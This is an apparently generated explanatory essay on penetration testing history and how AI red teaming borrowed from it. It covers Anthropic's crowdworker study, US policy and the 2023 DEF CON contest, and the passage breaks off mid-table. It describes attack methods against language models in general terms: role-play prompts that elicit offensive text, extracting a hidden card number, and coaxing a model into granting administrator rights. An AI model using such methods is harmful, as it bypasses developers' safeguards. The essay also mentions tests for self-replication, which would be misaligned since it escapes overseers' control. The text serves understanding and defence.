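# Penetration testing as the forerunner of AI red teaming, and as a model for it

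## Tiger teams and the first method of penetration testing, 1967 to 1995

A penetration test is an authorised, simulated attack on a computer system. The testers work within limits agreed with the owner and look for flaws that a real attacker could exploit. A flaw is an unintended capability of the system that lets someone break its security policy, the written rules on who may do what, such as read a file, change it or add new users. The US military took up the practice around 1970, using groups it called tiger teams to break into systems on their owners' behalf. The term red team covers any group that plays the adversary, but in computer security it usually means one that imitates a real attacker to test an organisation's defences as a whole, including its staff and procedures.

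AI developers have since borrowed the idea and much of the vocabulary. AI red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully or wrongly. One such system is a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. How far the older practice can guide the newer one depends on what the first penetration testers were trying to do, how they worked, and what they thought their results proved, which they were unusually blunt about.

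### Time-sharing and the malicious user

The need for such tests came from time-sharing. Early computers ran programs in batches, and users came back later to collect their output. Time-sharing systems, which arrived in the 1960s, let many people work on one machine at once from separate terminals. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how this affected security. Different users' programs and data now sat together in main memory, and the users worked out of sight of each other and of the operators. By 1963, the system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) served up to 24 people at a time. It had to stop one program from overwriting another, but few people on campus worried about snooping.

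The armed forces could not be so relaxed, because they wanted to keep Secret and Top Secret files on machines that people without the matching clearance would also use. Their practice had been to run each classified job in isolation, with the precautions its data required. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, written for the US Air Force, explained that time-sharing undid this separation by replacing visible, manual controls with controls inside the operating system. Protecting an operating system against deliberate attack is much harder than protecting it against its users' bugs, so one that survived bugs could not be assumed secure. Anderson's attacker, the "malicious user", has a legitimate account and can write and run his own programs.

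Computer scientists discussed the problem at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City in April 1967, in a session organised by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close government ties. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, supplied terminology and outlined the threats. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) then argued that the designer of a shared system must treat the programs running on it as hostile. He wanted the security-critical part of the operating system to be small, well tested and approved by an outside authority. He estimated that this would add about 10 percent to the cost, which proved too low. Misa, in *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)*, reports that practitioners and historians widely date the field from this session and the government report that followed. He also documents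 two earlier shared systems, one of them at the NSA, that shaped both the session and the report.

MacKenzie and Pottinger report that RAND staff had by then tried, on the government's behalf, to break into early time-sharing systems. *Data Security Research at The RAND Corporation* (Turn, Fredrickson and Hollingworth, 1972) describes a project that continued RAND's earlier penetration studies and aimed to develop methods of security assurance from them.

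Policy lagged behind the break-ins. In 1967 a large defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe that it also used for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of Defense found it had no rule to cover this. It set up a task force under Ware to recommend hardware and software safeguards for classified information on shared machines (History of Information, *Defense Science Board Task Force on Computer Security Reports on Security*). The Defense Science Board accepted the task force's report in February 1970, and RAND's edition (1970) became known as the Ware report. It proposed that the computer attach a security label to every user, terminal and file and prevent anyone from reading material above their clearance. It also stated that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test under every possible condition.

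Roger Schell, an Air Force major, thought the task force had listed problems but offered almost no solutions. In February 1972 he commissioned a second study from a panel run by the consultant James Anderson. The panel had growing evidence that existing systems were insecure. Between July 1971 and August 1972, teams from the intelligence agencies attacked a system that the Defense Intelligence Agency hoped to use for several levels of classified data and had already tested at length in-house. According to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history of the security work on the Multics operating system, the attackers took control of the machine from a remote terminal.

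The panel's main volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), reported that no known tiger team had yet failed. It estimated that working around insecure computers (duplicating machines, confining classified work to the night, and getting clearances for everybody) cost the Air Force alone about $100 million a year. It also estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break into a typical system, depending on how much its owner had already spent on securing it.

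| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of it rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned from scratch | $10 million | "blocked" |

By these figures, spending half a million dollars on repairs raises the attacker's cost by $5,000. The top two rows are based on experience with actual break-ins, but the bottom row is a forecast because the secure prototype the panel wanted did not yet exist.

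### The Multics evaluation

Most of the systems that testers broke into in these years had never been designed to resist deliberate attack, so their failure was not very surprising. Multics was a better test because MIT had designed it with security as a goal from the beginning. Honeywell sold it, and it was probably the most secure commercial operating system of its day. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted to use it for Secret and Top Secret work at the same time.

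According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), the Air Force had offered Honeywell a research contract to strengthen Multics, but Honeywell declined, saying the system was already secure enough. Paul Karger, then a young lieutenant, and Schell ran the test to show that it was not. They were therefore not neutral, though a working break-in is less open to bias than most kinds of evidence.

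They hypothesized, correctly, that the design of Multics was basically sound but that its implementation contained holes a small staff could find without much effort. Their report, published in June 1974, describes weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the procedures for running the system. The testers obtained and decrypted password files. They also altered the records of when files had last changed, which made up most of the system's audit trail at the time. They had first rehearsed on a duplicate Multics at another Air Force site, so that an administrator at the real target would have seen at most one odd event before the evidence disappeared.

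The most troubling result was that a trap door, a hidden piece of code that opens a way past the controls, could be planted during development and shipped to a customer. Honeywell was by then replacing the machine that Multics ran on with a newer model, the 6180, which the testers also examined briefly. Karger and Schell planted a trap door in the 6180 development system at MIT and then confirmed that Honeywell had shipped it to the Pentagon. It was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have let it do damage. The published report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until roughly a year later, when an odd error message turned up during an intensive audit at a General Motors site. The report also raised the possibility of a trap door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, which would reinsert itself each time the compiler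 was rebuilt. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a trap door.

The Air Force's contracts for computer time stated that it was for security testing, so nobody could question the test's legality. The testers used no privileged accounts on the systems they attacked and followed a rule of causing no real harm. They encrypted their attack programs, kept their notes in a safe suitable for Top Secret papers, and delayed publication until the flaws they described had been repaired. All the later professional standards cover these same points.

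Karger and Schell concluded in 1974 that nobody could certify Multics as secure, though it was adequate for the Pentagon if every user held at least a Secret clearance. Honeywell later added stronger controls, and in 1985 Multics earned a B2 rating, the third highest in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria. These were the Defense Department's criteria for grading secure systems, known as the Orange Book for the color of their cover.

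### The flaw hypothesis method

Clark Weissman, who had sat on Anderson's panel, turned this kind of work into a procedure called the flaw hypothesis method. He worked at the System Development Corporation, a RAND offshoot, and first published the method in 1973. The fullest account is Weissman (1995), a guideline he later wrote for the US Navy, included in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*.

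A functional test checks that a system does what its specification requires. No specification lists the system's flaws, so a penetration tester has to guess what the system might do that it should not. Weissman's method organises this guessing into four stages.

The method begins with flaw generation. The team studies the design documents, code and operating manuals, then meets for long sessions to attack the system on paper. Weissman lists the ten most productive sources of ideas, with past flaws in similar systems at the top. Others are unclear design, the places where two components meet, assumptions the designers never wrote down, and the operators' habits. Coding slips come last because they occur unpredictably. The team records each suspected flaw on its own sheet.

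In the next stage, flaw confirmation, the team ranks the sheets by how likely the flaw is and how much damage it would allow, and divides them up by expertise. The team does most of the checking at a desk, by reading code and reasoning about it, which Weissman compares to a physicist's thought experiment. Live attacks take a lot of resources, so the team saves them for flaws that are complicated or depend on timing. It runs them on a separate copy of the system because a successful attack may well crash the system.

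In the third stage, generalisation, the team works out what kind of flaw each confirmed one is and where else it might occur. One simple coding error in an IBM operating system turned out to be in a shared library macro, which had copied it into many other places. Testers also combine flaws that do little harm on their own. Weissman calls this beading, and in his best example, three "harmless" defects, one of them in the hardware, together give complete control of the machine.

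In the last stage, elimination, the team recommends repairs or, where a repair is impractical, outside protections such as tighter physical security or higher clearances for users. The official who approves the system for use decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

For weaker systems, those rated below B2, Weissman estimates from experience that four people working for six months will write about 1,000 hypotheses, assess the 400 most promising, and confirm between 50 and 100 flaws. Each confirmed flaw therefore takes one or two weeks of one person's work, and between one in eight and one in four of the assessed hypotheses prove correct. The team never examines the other 600 or so, some of which are probably correct too. Fatigue sets the six-month limit, rather than a shortage of flaws to find. Weissman found that the work exhausts people and that their productivity drops after about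 that long.

He insisted that testers should look for flaws rather than go after "booty". In the early 1980s, a sensitive agency challenged a team to reach a dummy file on a system it thought well protected. Within an hour, the team had effective control of the operating system, and a mistake in its code had made a terminal print endlessly in front of an agency observer. The agency called off the exercise. It had been shocked out of its confidence but had learned very little about what was wrong with its system, because a team chasing one file spends its time perfecting one route to it.

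The method depends on the security policy. Weissman calls the policy the most critical evidence a tester has because it defines success. A confirmed flaw is a failure of either the policy or its enforcement. Without written rules, a tester can show that a system does something surprising but not that it has done something forbidden. This is a difficulty for testing language models, whose developers have no comparably complete rules for behaviour.

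### What a test can prove, and the dispute over patching

None of the founders believed that a penetration test could show a system to be secure. Anderson argued in 1972 that a tiger team's results depend heavily on its members' skill. If they break in, the owner learns of some flaws, but if they fail, the system's security remains unknown. Karger and Schell repeated the point thirty years later, and Weissman, who devised the method, agreed that testing reveals little about flaws nobody has found. The Multics trap door shows why adding testers would not solve the problem. Whoever plants a trap door can make it respond only to a secret key, so that no plausible amount of trial and error will trigger it.

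Weissman made the more modest claim that a test that finds little can put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. The bound is useful to an owner who has some idea of who the attackers are, but it holds only if the testers were at least as skilled as those attackers. In an article first published in 1979, Schell (2015) thought that penetrating the military systems of the day took no more than the skills of a normally competent computer professional.

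The founders also doubted that finding and repairing flaws one at a time, which critics called "penetrate and patch", could ever make a badly designed system safe. An attacker needs only one flaw that the maker has missed. Anderson reported that after a successful break-in, the owner and manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it, which took 10 to 15 man-years. A second team then broke in again in less than one man-week. This example covers only one unnamed system, but the Multics developers reached the same view. Van Vleck writes that the break-ins taught them that they could not rely on patching errors one by one to remove them all, and that they needed a convincing proof instead.

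Anderson's panel proposed to make such a proof possible with an idea of Schell's, the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to read, change or run anything, the monitor checks the request against a list of what that user is allowed to do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system invokes it on every access, with no exceptions;
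- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third requirement addresses the problem of proof. Nobody can examine a whole operating system exhaustively, but if all the security rests on one small part, examining that part may be enough. The panel illustrated what the requirements rule out by applying them to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system itself ran with that check switched off, even when acting on a user's behalf, so the system failed the second requirement. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. The panel thought the record of successful break-ins was enough to show that the system did not resist tampering.

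The reference monitor proved harder to build than to describe. A project to reorganise Multics around a small security kernel, the software core of a reference monitor, began in the mid-1970s. Early prototypes suggested that the privileged core could shrink by about half, with a noticeable loss of speed. In 1976 the Air Force was ordered to stop its computer security research, and the redesign never reached the product. Later projects showed that a kernel could meet the Orange Book's highest standard, but Karger and Schell admit that the big vendors largely ignored these projects and would say customers were unwilling to pay.

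Weissman had put his name to the 1972 report that called patching futile. Two decades later he still thought "hack and patch" a losing strategy, and he granted that the experts who wanted security designed in from the start had substantial reasons. But he pointed out that most products improve in small steps, through new versions that fix old faults. He also denied that his method was hack and patch. A proof covers a design under stated assumptions, while a penetration test covers the whole working system: the policy, documents, hardware, software distribution, and people. In one of his examples, a computer operator ran a program that printed a picture of Santa Claus and his reindeer while quietly modifying the operating system. A formal proof of the kernel would not have covered the operator's judgement.

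He added that even systems in the top classes, which by definition should have no flaws, turned out to have some, though "far fewer". He gave figures for the weaker systems but no count for these, so a reader cannot tell how much testing added once the design was good. Still, the claim is modest and the examples support it. The Orange Book required both a reference monitor and a penetration test for its three highest ratings, in effect combining the two camps' approaches. It also required the repair of every known flaw, after which the testers had to start again in case the repairs had introduced new ones.

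Weissman could not settle how to buy such a test. A penetration test has no specification and no natural end, and he thought no sensible vendor could bid on one as a condition of having its product accepted. The government wanted testing before delivery, so that the vendor would pay for repairs, while vendors wanted it afterwards. In practice, testing came before delivery when the government was covering the vendor's costs, and after delivery when the price was fixed.

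## Penetration testing as a regulated profession, 1995 to 2026

Commercial testers found a practical answer to Weissman's question of how to buy a test with no natural end. They sell a fixed amount of work on an agreed list of targets, and the test ends when the paid work is done, however many flaws remain. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a guide for practitioners, gives the example of a customer who offers $100,000 for tests of 100 network addresses, or $1,000 each. That rate works only at that volume, so a tester who charges it for a small job can end up underpaid.

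Penetration testing gained customers as networks spread. IEEE's overview *Penetration Testing* dates its recognition as a discipline to the 1990s, when government and business came to depend on networked systems.

### The stages of an engagement

In September 2008, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published Special Publication 800-115, the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote it to replace a 2003 guide, and in May 2026 NIST still listed it as final, with no successor. Some of its advice is dated, such as searching newsgroups for information about a target, but the four phases still apply.

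During planning, before any testing begins, the client's management approves the test in writing, and the two sides agree on rules of engagement, which cover the scope, the permitted methods, the testers' legal protection and the reporting. The rules may ban certain tools or confine them to certain hours. If the testers will try to enter the building, the guards need a way to check that they are genuine.

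The written permission matters because a tester and a criminal may do the same things. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both make it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, so the intrusion is not a crime under these laws if the owner has consented to it. That consent covers only the agreed scope, and an owner cannot consent on behalf of anyone else. NIST therefore tells testers to verify that the client controls every public address it has listed.

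The client also decides how much to tell the testers:

- With no inside knowledge (a "black box" test), they start as a stranger would, with little more than a range of network addresses.
- With partial knowledge ("grey box"), they get the access and information of an ordinary employee and try to gain more privileges from there.
- With full knowledge ("white box"), they may get an administrator's access, design documents or source code, much as Weissman's teams did in the flaw hypothesis method.

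Starting without inside information is more realistic, but the testers then spend paid time learning what the client could have told them. Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a NIST summary of the publication, explains that testers who work from both outside and inside the network usually do the outside part first so that they don't carry inside information into it.

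Discovery begins with reconnaissance, in which the testers collect machine names, addresses and staff contacts from public registers and websites, and sometimes from the client's rubbish. They then use programs to scan the network and find which machines respond, which services those machines offer and which versions of software they run. Either a scanner or a person compares the results with databases of known flaws. Scanners are much faster than people, but they raise many false alarms and can miss new or obscure flaws.

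In the attack phase, the testers exploit the suspected flaws to confirm they are real. One common type is SQL injection, in which a website passes form input straight to its database, so a visitor can type in a database command and get the site to run it. A successful attack often gives the testers only a foothold, so they return to the discovery phase from there and look for the next flaw, chaining small flaws together as Weissman's teams did. Unlike those teams, they often attack the real system rather than a copy. NIST warns that this can damage systems, and that experienced testers can reduce the risk but never remove it.

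The testers keep logs throughout and finish with a report that describes each flaw, rates its risk and recommends a repair. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much harm would follow. The base score does not reflect how important the affected system is to the client, so a medium flaw on a payment server may matter more than a severe one on a machine that holds nothing of value.

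NIST's phases end with the report, but afterwards the client repairs the flaws and the testers repeat their attacks to see whether the repairs hold. A few flaws have no proper repair. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The industry blocks particular Spectre attacks where it can and relies on other layers of defence for the rest.

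### Disclosure, shared lists and bounties

A report on a client's badly configured firewall can stay private. But if the tester finds a fault in a product that thousands of other organisations also run, usually only the maker can repair it, and everyone who runs the product is exposed in the meantime. The accepted practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and publishes afterwards, much as Karger and Schell did with Multics. Sinha and colleagues count this among the established strengths of computer security and want AI testers to adopt it.

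The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation launched in 1999, gives individual public flaws their own numbers so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, became CVE-2014-0160. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, and Heartbleed belongs to CWE-125, reading past the end of a block of memory. Many unrelated programs have had flaws of that type. Defenders use CVE numbers to check whether they have a known flaw, while developers can use the CWE list to look for unknown ones, which is roughly what testers did within a single system in Weissman's generalisation stage.

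In a bug bounty scheme, a system's owner publishes rules on what outsiders may attack and pays for the valid flaws they report. Netscape, which made an early web browser, started such a scheme in 1995. The rules authorise the testing, and because the owner pays by result, the search can go on all year. But nobody knows how hard anyone has looked, so a month without reports is even weaker evidence that a system is secure than a penetration test that finds nothing.

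### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

A scan is one step in a penetration test, but a seller can pass off a cheap scan as the whole test. Under the guidance in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a scan alone does not count as a penetration test, and merely trying to exploit what the scan found is not an adequate test either.

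A red-team exercise is larger than a penetration test, and its name comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. RAND kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the NSA began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems. After the September 2001 attacks, such exercises increasingly included physical break-ins and attempts to deceive staff.

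| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | List known flaws that may be present | Confirm flaws by exploiting them, and see how far they lead | Find out whether the organisation can detect and stop a realistic attack |
| Scope | Many machines, checked automatically | Often a single system or environment | The whole organisation, including staff and procedures |
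| Defenders warned? | Usually | Often, though some tests are covert | No |

According to Radack, warning the defenders makes a test cheaper and safer, while a covert test gives a better picture of everyday security. But covert testers miss some flaws and leave some controls untested because they have to spend so much time staying hidden.

A red team usually has a set goal, such as reaching a particular database. Weissman objected to this kind of hunt for "booty", and his objection still applies if the client wants as full a list of flaws as possible. It is weaker if the client wants to know how well its defenders perform, since one realistic attack route may be enough to show that.

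### Compulsory tests for card payments and European finance

The Orange Book's testing rules applied to products, while later rules applied to organisations and the systems they were already running. In the United States, a 2002 law known as FISMA requires federal agencies to test their security at least once a year, though not necessarily with a penetration test.

The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. It covers merchants, payment processors, banks and service providers that store, process or transmit card data, or that could affect its security. It is an industry standard rather than a law, and the card brands and the banks that process merchants' payments decide who has to comply. The current version, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1*, work on the next one was just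 beginning in June 2026. Requirement 11.4 obliges organisations to:

- run penetration tests from both outside and inside the network at least once every 12 months, and after any significant upgrade or change;
- test the barriers between the card systems and the rest of the network, if they rely on such barriers, at least once every 12 months and after any change to them (every six months for service providers);
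- correct the exploitable flaws, in line with their own assessment of the risk, and repeat the test to verify the corrections.

The tester may be an employee or an outside contractor, but must be qualified and organisationally independent. The PCI Security Standards Council does not require testers to come from its own approved lists. Since 31 March 2025, cloud companies and others that host many customers on shared equipment have had to let customers run tests or show them evidence of equivalent testing.

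The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in 2022 and applied since January 2025, sets two levels of testing for financial firms. At the basic level, all but the smallest firms must run appropriate tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical or important function. The possible tests include penetration tests, scans, code reviews and questionnaires, so a firm could meet this duty without a penetration test. The testers must be independent but may be in-house. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor, confirms that Austria has no special accreditation for these testers.

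The higher level is the threat-led penetration test, which despite its name is a red-team exercise. Firms that the authorities select must run one on live systems at least every three years, although an authority can ask for a longer or shorter interval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) lists the firms that must test by default. They include systemically important banks, the central institutions that clear trades and hold securities, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the biggest electronic-money firms, trading venues and insurers. An authority can excuse a listed firm whose risks do not justify the test, and can add unlisted firms.

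DORA is also stricter about who may do the work. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, at least two more testers with two years each, five references and insurance. A firm may use its own staff if the authority agrees, but it must hire outside testers for every third test. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outside testers. Every firm must also use an outside provider for threat intelligence, which is research into who is likely to attack it and how. In exceptional cases, a firm can hire people who don't meet the experience requirements, provided it deals with the added risk.

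The researchers propose attack scenarios, and the firm picks at least three. The testers then have at least 12 weeks to reach agreed targets, called flags. Inside the firm, only a small control team and top management know about the test, because defenders who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can try the later steps too. This partly addresses Weissman's objection to hunting booty.

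When the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders, who write their own account of it. Within ten weeks, the defenders and testers replay what each side did. The firm then sends the authority a plan that gives the root cause of each finding, the proposed repair and the people responsible for it. In return, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, which does not certify that the firm is secure.

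### Whether compulsory tests become a formality

A firm that has to test every year has a reason to buy the cheapest test that satisfies the rule. It chooses and pays the tester, who may hope for the same job next year. Under PCI DSS, the firm can also reduce what the test covers by isolating its card systems from the rest of its network. This isolation is also good security, so an outsider who sees a narrow test cannot easily tell whether the firm is careful or reluctant to be tested.

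The evidence that firms behave this way is mostly indirect. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that a scan is not a penetration test, probably because some firms had tried to submit scans as tests. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "performative" when nobody tracks the findings and verifies the repairs, but they are writing about AI developers and don't count cases. NIST suggests that a yearly penetration test may be enough, given the cost and the danger to live systems, with regular scans in between. Even for a firm that means well, this timing is a weakness, because a test describes the system as it was at the time, and a network that changes every week may look different eleven months later.

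Defenders can reply that the rules anticipate much of this. PCI DSS requires a new test after any significant change, and another after the repairs. Its guidance also rejects the idea that a firm can pass a penetration test. It states that a test that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester and is no credit to the firm's security. This is a harsher verdict than Anderson's. Even so, a mediocre tester who finds a few easy flaws would satisfy the letter of the rule.

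DORA's threat-led test would be much harder to reduce to a token exercise, because the authority approves the scope and the attack plan, can reject the testers, and follows the work from start to finish. But the Commission considers this test too complex and risky to impose on firms that do not clearly need it. Most firms face only the yearly duty, which leaves far more to their own judgement, and the objection is most convincing for them. Both sides argue from incentives and the wording of rules. Comparing later breaches at firms that tested thoroughly with those at firms that tested minimally would be better evidence.

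## How AI developers and the White House took up red teaming, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, computer security had professional testers, bug bounties and accepted rules for disclosing flaws. AI developers had very little of this, and outsiders had few ways to check a developer's claim that its system was safe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) suggested that AI developers borrow these practices from computer security. Its proposals included outside audits, bounties for people who report bias or safety problems, shared records of AI incidents, and red-team exercises.

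"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 report, defined red teaming much as computer security did, as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" by people who adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. It recommended that every organisation developing AI run such exercises and share its tools for them. Few developers had the expertise, so the report also proposed a community of red teamers drawn from several companies, which would spread the cost and let smaller firms benefit. Trade secrets would make this difficult, and a shared team might test every system in the same way and give everyone a false sense of security.

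Brundage and colleagues admitted that finding flaws in AI systems is not exactly like finding them in ordinary software. They noted, for instance, that an AI developer might sensibly pay for a report of a problem it could not fix, because users would still benefit from an accurate account of what the system does badly.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Two years later, the AI developer Anthropic published the experiment *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it "behave badly". After each message, the assistant offered two answers and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's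 success from 0 to 4. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks.

The workers did not know which model they were talking to. There were three sizes of model and four types:

- a plain language model, given one sample conversation to imitate;
- a "prompted" model, given 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 answers and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful;
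- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model itself so that its answers earn high ratings from the scoring model.

Rejection sampling made the assistant hardest to attack, though often because it avoided answering. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, but the other types did not. That result depends on the scoring model, which was also used to train the RLHF models, so some improvement by this measure was to be expected. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

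Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful", because they considered it complex and subjective, and relied on the workers' judgement instead. They had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised this to 0.49. Tiger teams did not have this problem, because they judged success by whether they controlled the machine.

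The crowd's testing also had gaps. About 50 workers produced about 80 percent of the attacks. Workers were paid by the task, and some reused a template, changing a word or two each time. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the training data included code. Anthropic's staff had found that they could get the RLHF model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the published data did not include this type of attack.

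### From breaking in to bad output

By this point, "red teaming" meant something different. A penetration tester obtains something that the security policy denies, such as a file, a password or control of the machine. Anthropic's crowdworkers were allowed to type whatever they liked, and the assistant was supposed to answer, so the failure was in the content of the answer, not in any access gained. The exercise also had no defenders to surprise, although testing defenders is the main purpose of a conventional red-team exercise.

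Repairing an AI model also differs from repairing software. Ganguli and colleagues counted updating the model as part of red teaming, and used the workers' choices as training data for the scoring model. This kind of training makes bad answers rarer, but it does not block a route of attack the way correcting a line of code can. Even the models with the best average scores still produced many harmful answers.

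The skills required also differ. Michigan Public (2023) reported that competitors in a later contest attacked with words instead of code or hardware, so anyone could take part. This made testers much easier to recruit and public contests possible.

### Government policy from 2023 to 2026

On 4 May 2023, the White House announced that leading AI developers would open their models to public testing at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) named Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and described the event as a "public evaluation" without using the term red teaming. Thousands of people would examine how well the models matched the government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the companies could then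 fix the problems.

The term appeared in July, at the top of a list of voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" of their models or systems, which would cover national security, misuse and harm to society, among other things. For major releases, they would draw on independent experts and give significant attention to five subjects:

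- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- help with finding and exploiting software flaws;
- the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems, including physical ones;
- the ability of models to copy themselves;
- bias, discrimination and other societal risks.

The companies also promised bounties or contests for outsiders who found weaknesses, and public reports that included the results of adversarial testing. But the July text set no penalty for breaking the promises and assigned nobody to check compliance. Its promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, which exempted every product already on the market. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced model. A company that trailed its rivals would therefore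 have to test its next big model even if the rivals had already released more powerful ones. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave AI red teaming an official definition. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calls it a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which is very close to the wording of 2020. But its examples start with "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and also include undesirable behaviours, limitations and risks of misuse. The order also says that red teams "most often" use adversarial methods, so these methods are usual but optional. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the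 White House's Executive Order* pointed out that this definition is broader than red teaming in security, where imitating an attacker is central.

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. It also required the Commerce Department to make companies report their red-team results for the most powerful models, provisionally those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report then, although some press reports described the requirement as a duty to test. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

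His own order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead has the government develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using this arrangement as the basis for compulsory licensing. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the order's structure as close to the Biden-era requirement, but the resemblance is limited because the new order does not mention red teaming or call for test results. Measuring how well a model can hack also differs from testing whether someone can use prompts to bypass its safeguards, though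 officials with access could attempt both.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. DORA's testing rules, by contrast, apply to the financial firms that run the systems being tested.

### The DEF CON contest of 2023

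The contest the White House had announced ran for two and a half days in August 2023. SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and AI Village, which runs AI events at DEF CON, organised it. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, which may be why CyberScoop counted nine.

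Players had 50 minutes, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and could choose among 21 challenges. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial data, records 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, including the models' replies. The slides match each challenge to one or more principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, such as privacy or protection from algorithmic discrimination. The Blueprint thus took the place of a security policy, although it was a government's statement of principles, not a rulebook that any of the companies had written for its model.

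Two of the challenges resembled a conventional break-in. One required the player to extract a hidden credit card number, and the other to persuade a model acting as a company's systems administrator to grant administrator rights. These two accounted for about a fifth of the conversations. In most of the others, players tried to get the model to make false, biased or harmful statements.

Players who thought they had met a challenge submitted the conversation for grading. The graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42 percent. The slides give 45.39 percent, which does not match their own counts. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gave a success rate of 15.5 percent, which is the same 2,702 as a share of all conversations, including those players never submitted. The table combines the slides' conversation counts with success rates from the organisers'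 2024 report, as given in ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*.

| Challenge: get the model to... | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| do mathematics incorrectly | 1,668 | 76% |
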